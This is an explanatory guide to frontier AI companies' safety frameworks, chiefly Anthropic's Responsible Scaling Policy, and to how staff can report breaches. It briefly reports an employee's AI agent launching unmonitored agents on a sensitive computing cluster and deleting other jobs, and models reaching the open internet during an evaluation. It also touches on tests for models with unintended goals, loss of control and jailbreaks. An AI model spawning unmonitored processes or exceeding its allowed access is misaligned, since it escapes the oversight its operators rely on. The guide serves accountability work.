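# AI companies' safety commitments and how employees can report breaches of them

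## What AI safety frameworks promise, and why breaches are usually seen first by staff

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish one and follow it.

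"Severe" refers to harm on a large scale. In its first framework, Anthropic (2023) had in mind events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The usual worries are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that nobody can keep up with the dangers.

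### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will take certain precautions before going further. One example comes from the October 2024 version of the RSP, reproduced as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. If a model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to adopt stricter protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards.

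Most of the work is in determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under that version of the policy, Anthropic first asked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. If it was, staff ran a larger set of tests, using a version of the model without safety training so that refusals would not hide what it could do. They wrote up the results in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the policy, then decided whether the model was safely below the threshold. If the evidence was too weak to show that, Anthropic promised to act as though the model had crossed it.

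Other companies use different names for similar procedures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine recurring elements, though few appear in all twelve.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that would call for new protections | 9 |
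| Full elicitation | Test hard enough that results do not understate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | Say when and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limit what users can get the model to do | 12 |
| Weight security | Keep unauthorised people from obtaining the weights | 11 |
| Halting deployment | Hold a model back if protections are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop building the model in the same situation | 8 |
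| Accountability | Set up oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the document from time to time | 12 |

The totals make the documents look a little better than they are. Cohere's framework, for instance, deals more with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophe. A written threshold can also leave a lot to the company's discretion. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That may well be sensible, since tests of dangerous abilities are crude, but it means that a reader of the framework cannot work out from a test score alone what OpenAI should have done.

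### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that set stricter rules for laboratories handling more dangerous pathogens. The company committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety rules for their level.

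The idea spread through a summit. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), undertook to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
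- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if they could not;
- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counts at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier.

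The list of leading developers with frameworks does not appear to have grown in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine major developers in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The five with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) were all already on METR's list. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had none, although Mistral and Z.ai had both signed at Seoul. A smaller developer could have published a framework without appearing in the index.

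The contents of the frameworks have changed more than their number. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check whether a company has a framework on its website and whether a promised report came out on time. For example, in version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out its models' dangers and the protections against them. Outsiders can also grade the quality of what a company has written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gives quotations and reasoning for the scores.

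It is much harder to see whether the company then did what it wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which checks who honoured the Seoul commitments, credits Google DeepMind and Meta with publishing a framework but adds that "the extent of implementation is not clear". Anthropic gets a better mark for having substantially implemented its framework, but the evidence is Anthropic's own answer to a survey. For the 2026 index, four of the nine companies sent no answers.

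A model often does better on safety tests when the tester lets it reason step by step, or gives it many attempts and keeps the best one. Testers call this elicitation. If they do too little of it, a dangerous model can look harmless, and readers can't detect the problem from the published score.

This has happened in a mild form at Anthropic. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed its lapses, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, including the two just described. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and they do sound small. But it is hard to see how an outsider could have spotted any of them, and the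 public knows about them because the company chose to publish them.

Safeguards are similarly hard to check from outside. An outsider can send a public chatbot dangerous requests, and if it refuses, that is decent evidence that its filters are on. But this test doesn't cover the copies a company uses internally, or the trusted customers whom Anthropic exempts from some filters. Outsiders also can't look up who has access to the model's weights.

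Professional evaluators can learn more than other outsiders when companies invite them in. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed evidence that the companies had not made public. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they decided which of that evidence METR could disclose. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review about once a year. The review will check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

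Employees have information that the public doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. The company also counts on these employees as a check, noting that they "will be in a position to raise concerns" if the public version leaves out something that matters. The engineer who ran a test also knows whether it was rushed, which the report may not show.

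The claim that staff usually see a breach first is a strong inference from who has access to what, but access inside a company is limited too. Developers divide sensitive knowledge between teams for security reasons, and an employee may find one strange log entry without ever seeing the decision behind it.

### The vocabulary of reporting

A whistleblower is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. A worried note to a manager counts as whistleblowing, as does a leak to a newspaper. Internal reporting means raising a concern with someone inside the company, such as a manager, a designated officer or the people who run a hotline. External reporting means taking the concern to a government body or another recipient outside the company. Official recipients for AI staff include California's Attorney General and the European AI Office, which has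 an online tool for reports, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR researchers wrote for AI staff.

Retaliation is harming someone at work because they reported a concern. Dismissal is the obvious form, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many large developers have signed, also mentions demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. Subtler acts, such as leaving someone out of meetings, can also do damage and are harder to prove.

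People often confuse anonymity with confidentiality. A report is anonymous if the recipient does not know who made it, and confidential if the recipient knows but promises not to tell others. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because someone who reports confidentially depends on the recipient to keep that promise.

### When a concern is a breach

Noncompliance is conduct by a company or its staff that departs from the commitments in the company's framework. For example, if a framework requires testing a model for weapons-related abilities before release, and a manager skips the test to meet a launch date, that is noncompliance even if the model later proves harmless.

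Many serious complaints are disagreements with a company's strategy rather than reports of a breach. An employee may think that the company is moving too fast, or that it should not work with the military, while the company keeps every promise in its framework. The same distinction applies to changes in the framework itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Because that change went through these steps, an employee who strongly objects to it has a disagreement, but would have a breach to report if executives had changed the policy without going to the board.

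Some dangers don't breach any commitment, because a framework covers only the risks its writers thought to include. METR's comparison shows that these risks vary widely between companies. In December 2025 Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not loss of control. A Meta employee who saw signs at that time that a model could escape its developers' control could have raised a serious concern, but could not have reported it as a breach of the framework. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, but employees will face the same problem when the next unforeseen risk appears.

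The distinction affects what protection a person can expect. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 protects certain risk staff in California who report either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. A warning about an unlisted danger can therefore qualify for protection even if there has been no breach, but an objection to strategy alone does not.

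An employee will not always know which kind of concern they have. Anthropic commits to require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" if it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors. Two colleagues can read the same argument and disagree about whether the company has broken its commitment or made a judgment call.

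## How a published promise becomes something that can be breached

To report a breach, an employee needs a sentence in the framework and a fact that contradicts it. If a company promises a report by a certain date and misses the deadline, the breach is hard to dispute. But some sentences are so vague that almost no fact could contradict them.

### Four kinds of promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, contains promises that range from fixed duties to goals. Fixed duties have a date or a number attached. Conditional duties begin only when the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold. Governance duties cover who approves, reviews and oversees the work. Goals are targets that the company hopes to reach. Anthropic keeps them in a separate document, the Frontier Safety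 Roadmap, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the ones it has completed or changed.

| Kind of promise | A clause from Anthropic | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duty | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." | Seven months pass without a report |
| Conditional duty | An outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D" ("it" being a model) | Records show that executives reached this conclusion and commissioned no review |
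| Governance duty | "We will regularly conduct an internal review of our implementation of this policy." | Nobody can produce a review |
| Goal | "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method for classifier guards", by 1 January 2027 | Missing the date breaches nothing, but concealing the miss would |

Fixed duties are the simplest, but some apply only after the company makes a judgement. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed in public. (A misaligned model acts in ways its developers did not intend.) If the people responsible put off deciding, the 30 days don't begin, and a colleague who thinks they are stalling can't point to a missed deadline.

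Anthropic published its safety analysis of a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to gentic.news, critics complained that this was too late because some users outside the company already had the model. The site is a weak source, and its report does not establish who was right. Under version 3.4, one duty to publish an analysis begins when Anthropic decides to "publicly deploy" a much more capable model, so people can still dispute whether a release to a few selected customers counts.

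Conditional duties leave the most to the company's judgment. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and the doubling looks likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally amounted to a ninefold scale-up in a year, the doubled pace would be about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one.

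No single measurement can settle whether a model can replace Anthropic's researchers. The closest is CoBench, an internal test in which a model tries to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports a score of 62.8% for an unreleased model, Model 2. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a full substitute for its researchers. But the 85% is not in the RSP, so executives would not break a promise if a future model scored 86% and they decided, for other reasons, that it could not replace the staff.

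An employee in this position would need evidence about how the executives reached their decision. For example, emails might show that they believed the model had crossed the threshold but said otherwise. Or someone might have left a bad result out of the Risk Report, which has to document Anthropic's evaluations and their results. A sincere but poor judgement is much harder to report as a breach. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same difficulty, because OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by what it calls a holistic judgment, and Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has reached one of its "Critical Capability Levels".

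Some of Anthropic's conditions also depend on its competitors. When it is clearly ahead, Anthropic promises to make a strong safety case and, if necessary, to delay development while the lead lasts. If all the competitors with highly capable models can make such a case, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay development until it does. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies. Its staff will usually know even less about rival laboratories.

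Conditional duties can still come into force. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's short Swedish news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that is right, some of these duties now apply.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has carried out its governance duties, but an employee who handles the board's papers can check fairly easily. After approving a Risk Report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the internal feedback on it. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

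One governance clause affects all the others because it gives the RSO the duty of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The RSO is also responsible for carrying out the policy and is one of the people who receive reports of noncompliance. So when a clause is ambiguous, the person who decides what it means may have a stake in the answer, which is a good reason for Anthropic to offer staff other recipients for these reports as well.

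Goals come with a warning that they are "not hard commitments". The one in the table concerned jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding them at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. In October it announced that it had met the goal, almost three months early. Employees could not have reported a failure to meet the goal as a breach, but they could have reported Anthropic for leaving that failure out of its next Risk Report, because the company promises to discuss goals that it misses.

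### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, the RSP was based on a broad promise that staff could hold the company to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced two columns for each dangerous ability. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other lists what it recommends that the whole industry do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own.

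New biological weapons illustrate the difference. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected that a model able to give substantial help to a state weapons programme would require stricter protections, called ASL-4. The closest threshold in version 3.4 concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon. For these models, Anthropic's recommendation to the industry would probably mean security at about level SL4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is strong enough to hold off well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses. If it released such a model with only improved ASL-3 protections, an employee could object that the company was falling short of its own view of what safety requires, but the release would not be a breach.

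Critics say this weakened the commitments. The Future of Life Institute counted it among the retreats from unilateral pauses that it found at four companies. thezvi complains more broadly that developers were originally supposed to agree in advance on what they would do if certain things happened, and have proved unable to stick to this. On this view, a commitment is most useful when the company has come to think that keeping it is a mistake, because a company under commercial pressure will find reasons to make an exception.

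Anthropic replies that the risk to the world depends on all developers together. If the careful ones stopped and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do research on the strongest models. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic also said the new measures would increase transparency and accountability.

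The argument about competitors is a reasonable case that the old promise was unwise, but it doesn't rebut the charge that the new one is weaker. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. The claim about accountability is stronger, because version 3.0 introduced regular Risk Reports, which come with many dates and approvals that staff can check. Employees can now identify more breaches of procedure, but the most important substantive commitment is gone, because Anthropic can go ahead with a model that falls short of its recommendations as long as it says so and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

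The company has since amended the policy four times.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect on what staff can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies what doubling the pace of progress means; says Anthropic may pause even when no clause requires it | Little, since a freedom to pause is not a duty |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust | More governance duties to check |
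| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; adjusts when Anthropic must analyse a single model | Different conditions for some duties |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; requires disclosure of redactions; limits who must receive the full Risk Report | A new duty to check, but fewer people able to check the report |

Before July, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share it with at least 200 of them. Anthropic's reason is that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but the change leaves fewer employees who could notice if the public version omits something important.

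The other change covers cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold for automated research, because the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. An employee who could show that AI had made researchers several times faster would therefore have no breach to report if overall progress had not sped up.

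### Changing a promise before it falls due

A company that can amend its framework can avoid breaching a clause by amending it in time. Whether doing so is itself noncompliance depends on how the company makes the amendment. Anthropic must take an amendment through its board and the Trust, publish the new text by the day it takes effect, and list the differences. An amendment that meets these conditions is valid even if its timing lets the company avoid a breach.

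Anthropic has come close to this at least once. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. At the time, the company held all its models to the lower ASL-2 standard. The ASL-3 standard first applied later that month, when the company released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards. An employee who knew that the company could not stop such a thief could have reported a breach under the old wording, but not under the new one.

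Anthropic argued that the few employees who might steal the weights added little to the risk, because the main danger was that large numbers of people might get access to a model without its safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and Anthropic still had to treat a model as over any threshold it could not rule out. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The current threshold for automated research concerns replacing the entire research staff, and applies only if Anthropic determines that a model has reached it.

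This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule to escape it. A rewrite of that size must have taken longer than two weeks, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the threshold did not require one. But before the change, an employee could argue that the company had failed to prove its case, whereas afterwards the employee would have to show that the company had reached a conclusion and ignored it.

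Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists changes to the RSP since the previous report, including new definitions of the thresholds for automated research and for new weapons. Readers must work out how the thresholds have changed before they can tell whether the models are closer to them. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since nobody would dare to write strict ones otherwise. But he thinks companies should need a much stronger reason to do so when a decision is pending, and should put up with some real drawbacks even when a rule has come to look silly.

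Under the RSP, Anthropic "will strive to avoid" weakening Roadmap goals simply because it cannot achieve them, but the RSP has no similar clause for its thresholds. A last-minute change to a threshold is noncompliance only if Anthropic doesn't follow the procedure for making it, for example if executives act on new wording before the board approves it or the company publishes the text late.

An amendment also shouldn't erase an earlier breach. It makes sense to judge a company's conduct by the version of its policy in force at the time, as Anthropic did when it reviewed the policy's first year.

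### The lapses of October 2024

The review covered Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, and the company published the results alongside version 2.0. The clearest lapse was a late round of tests. The policy set a fixed deadline for them, so the dates alone were enough to show the breach.

The other lapses concerned how staff carried out the tests. They left out elicitation techniques and a safety margin, the sixfold "scaling buffer". They also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for measuring autonomy. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better, but acknowledged that one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.

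Anthropic found these lapses by checking its own record, and its account does not mention any employee reporting them. Some employees must have known about some of them beforehand, because an internal report on the models' capabilities had already disclosed the missing test methods. Anthropic wrote that it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the policy in a small number of instances, but did not call the lapses noncompliance. The late tests were noncompliance in the ordinary sense, though very minor.

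Anthropic dealt with three of the four lapses by changing the text. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates, and cleared up the ambiguity about changing tasks. For the fourth, the missing test methods, it promised to do better under the existing rule by systematically tracking the gaps.

The company had decent reasons for allowing more time. It had found that a three-month cycle pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict a safety buffer with confidence. Still, the change is awkward for anyone thinking of making a report, because an employee who had correctly pointed out the delay would have seen the company respond by doubling the time allowed.

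### Eleven months without bioweapon filters

The second case is much more serious. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that these filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate them. The filters were off there from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

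The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so suspicious conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and the Risk Report concedes that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it considers. It adds that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

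Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but the company relied on luck for most of a year, and the outcome could have been worse.

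Several clauses could apply, because the policy changed during those eleven months. Until 24 February 2026, the relevant clause was the ASL-3 deployment standard, which required safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. From version 2.0 onwards, the standard allowed looser rules for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, as long as the company relied on access controls and monitoring instead. The contractor platforms do not appear to have met that condition, because Anthropic had left the vetting to vendors whose checks were often weak, and the flag that removed the filters also removed the monitoring. On the published facts, this looks like a breach of a substantive safety commitment.

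The answer is less clear for the last weeks of the gap. In the current text, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers, and the changelog lists no change to this clause since version 3.0. Leaving the filters off for tens of thousands of people is hard to reconcile with that promise. But Anthropic also promises that when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. The August disclosure arguably satisfied this clause, but on that reading almost any failure would count as compliance as long as the company eventually disclosed it.

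The case also undercuts Anthropic's argument from May 2025, when it stopped requiring protection against insiders. Anthropic said the real danger was large numbers of people using models without safeguards, but that same month it began giving tens of thousands of contractors this kind of access, apparently without realising it.

It is unclear how Anthropic discovered the gap or whether an employee reported it. thezvi's section-by-section review of the Risk Report mentions neither a staff report nor a finding of noncompliance in discussing this episode. A report may still have played a part without the public being told. Under the RSP, Anthropic must notify the board if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public.

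His commentary does describe how other failures in the same report came to light, and none of them began with a formal complaint:

- Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models. Staff found out while looking into strange behaviour in a recent one.
- An employee's AI agent started other agents, without monitoring, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. People noticed when it deleted other jobs, apparently by accident.
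- Models had open access to the internet 141,006 times in an evaluation that should not have allowed it. Anthropic discovered this in a large review that it began after similar problems at OpenAI.

Formal reports may be a poor way to catch mistakes like these, because an employee can only report a problem that someone has noticed. The people most likely to notice the classifier mistake were engineers who knew what the flag did, or contractors who saw the model answer questions it should have refused. The RSP promises a reporting process for "Anthropic staff", but the contractors worked for outside vendors, so they would have to check the company's separate noncompliance policy to find out whether they could use the process.

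Employees also had little reason to look for the problem, since Anthropic's own assessments were reassuring. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the risk very low. In August, it revised the February rating from very low to low.

### Promises with no enforcer

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as voluntary. It has given its board, staff and outside reviewers some means of holding it to the policy, but Anthropic wrote the rules, interprets them and can change them. California law can make following a published framework a legal duty, though Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond the RSP in separate documents. Without such a law, a company that breaks its commitments mainly risks its reputation and its employees' trust.

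Promises that companies make to governments are not necessarily any more enforceable. President Trump called the White House accord of September 2026 "morally binding". A company can still breach such a promise, and others can point out the breach, but no court or regulator can order the company to comply, and no official is responsible for acting on an employee's report.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 give some idea of how much a moral obligation achieves. The companies publicly promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, so anyone could check whether they had. Most published something, which they might not have done without the promise, but six still had no framework ten months after the deadline.

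A promise of this kind becomes easier to report if the company copies it into its own framework. Anthropic did something similar with version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was partly meant to satisfy an earlier set of voluntary White House commitments from 2023. The company's reporting process covers "potential noncompliance with this policy", so an employee who saw Anthropic break a promise to the government could use that process only if the same conduct also broke the RSP.

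## Anthropic's noncompliance policy, step by step

Anthropic sets out its reporting process in a separate document, the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*. For more than a year after the company adopted such a policy, only insiders could read it.

### From a promise to a public document

In its first RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic promised procedures that would "ensure verifiable compliance" with its other commitments. These included appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In 2024 the company announced that it had also adopted a noncompliance policy, which let employees anonymously tell the RSO about problems with how the RSP was being carried out.

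The announcement started an argument on an online forum about whether Anthropic should publish the policy itself. One commenter welcomed anonymous reporting but wanted details, and could think of no reason to withhold them except that they might look weak. An Anthropic employee replied that a PDF matters little compared with whether the company upholds the policy and staff see it as a real option, and said both were true at Anthropic. The employee added that internal documents take time to prepare for release and that critics may seize on a misreading.

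The commenter conceded that companies get too little credit for publishing good policies and that secrecy is therefore weak evidence of a bad one. But a company with a weak or fake system could make the same announcement, so the commenter suggested showing the policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion of it.

The employee was right that practice matters more than the document, but that is an odd reason to withhold the document, which is the only part outsiders can check. Publishing the policy has since proved useful, because several of the gaps described below can be seen only by comparing it with the RSP.

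Another commenter asked where an employee with serious concerns could go outside the company. The Anthropic employee thought this was a question for governments, and doubted that a government had any reason to get involved in a private company's voluntary commitments. That was a fair answer in 2024, but California has since passed SB 53, which gives the state a reason to get involved.

In version 2.2 of the RSP (May 2025), Anthropic said the process had to let staff anonymously notify the RSO of possible noncompliance, protect them from retaliation, and provide a way to escalate reports about the RSO to at least one board member. Anthropic wrote that it "will also establish" a policy on these matters, although it had announced one the year before. The wording may have been a leftover, or the 2024 policy may not yet have covered everything.

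Anthropic published the document in December 2025. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, had been campaigning since July for companies to publish such documents, with more than 35 signatories. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) counts Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The second claim is a little generous, since SB 53 was due to come into force about two weeks later.

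Anthropic soon revised the published policy, releasing the new version to its staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. That version is still current. When Anthropic updated its RSP page on 2 December 2026, the page linked to the same February file. The RSP has meanwhile gone from version 3.0 to 3.4, but the wording of its clause on noncompliance reporting has not changed.

### What the February revision changed

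The RSP contains many of Anthropic's promises about investigations and the board, so it makes sense to read each version of the noncompliance policy with the RSP from the same period. The table pairs the December text with version 2.2 and the February text with version 3.0.

| | December 2025, with RSP 2.2 | February 2026, with RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Reports to the RSO, with an outside tool, NAVEX, for anonymous ones | Email or a third-party hotline, plus informal inquiries that do not count as reports |
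| Alternatives to the RSO | The company's President, if the report is about the RSO | At least one executive who does not report to the RSO, for any report |
| Reports about the RSO | RSP promises a way to escalate them to the board | RSP promises that at least one recipient will be a board member |
| Discretion over investigating | None in the RSP for any potential noncompliance "reported or otherwise identified" | None in the RSP for a report, but an informal inquiry triggers no investigation |
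| Routine news to the board | "Regularly", on substantial cases and overall trends | Every quarter, on all reports, "whether substantiated or not" |
| Information for the public | Anthropic "will also periodically release information on internal reports" | Anthropic "may provide public notice" of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |

Under version 2.2, the RSO updated the board on "substantial" cases, and someone had to decide which cases qualified. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to tell the board about every report, including those that an investigation did not confirm. Directors can therefore ask why the company rejected a complaint that they might not have heard about under the earlier version.

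Staff also have more choice about whom to approach. An employee who doesn't trust the RSO to be impartial can now go to someone else without accusing the RSO of anything.

The duty to investigate, however, has become narrower. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to look into potential noncompliance regardless of how it came to light, so an informal question could in principle have triggered the duty. Under version 3.0, the explicit duty starts "when we receive a report", and the February policy does not count informal outreach as a report. Anthropic has not promised to investigate after an informal question, though it still can and often will.

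The governance section of version 3.0 also omits the earlier promise to periodically release information to the public about internal reports. Anthropic's summary of the February revision to the noncompliance policy mentions more reporting channels, the informal pathway and alignment with version 3.0, but not this omission.

### The route to the board

A formal report goes through these steps:

1. An employee who suspects noncompliance sends an email or uses the hotline, which an outside company runs. They can give their name or stay anonymous.
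2. Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team carries out triage, which means sorting the reports and directing them to the right person.
3. The RSO or another leader named in the policy investigates.
4. If the investigation substantiates the report, Anthropic takes corrective action in proportion to the problem. It documents the report and its findings.
5. The board receives an update every quarter. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic notifies the board promptly and may also tell the public.

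Anthropic expects the reporter to act in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that the allegation could be true, without malicious intent. The reporter does not need proof. This standard is sensible because an employee who notices a missing test result will rarely know why it is missing, and the investigation is meant to find out.

It is less clear who can report noncompliance. In the RSP, Anthropic offers the process to "Anthropic staff". The December version of the noncompliance policy was "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members", but AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models. AIWI planned to ask Anthropic how far the policy extended to these partners and to the company's wider workforce. Anthropic's summary of the February revision mentions no change on this point.

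The uncertainty matters for people like the contractors who talked to models without bioweapon filters. Even if they couldn't use the hotline, they might have been able to report the problem by email. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an address where users of its services can report safety issues and jailbreaks. A message there might have alerted someone to the missing filters, but Anthropic's promises about investigating noncompliance reports and informing the board would not obviously have applied to it.

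### A skipped evaluation

Suppose Anthropic states in its latest Risk Report that it runs an alignment test on every new model before staff begin using it. The test checks for signs that a model has goals its developers did not intend. Suppose also that an engineer notices a new model has been writing code on the company's systems since Monday, and she can't find a result for the test.

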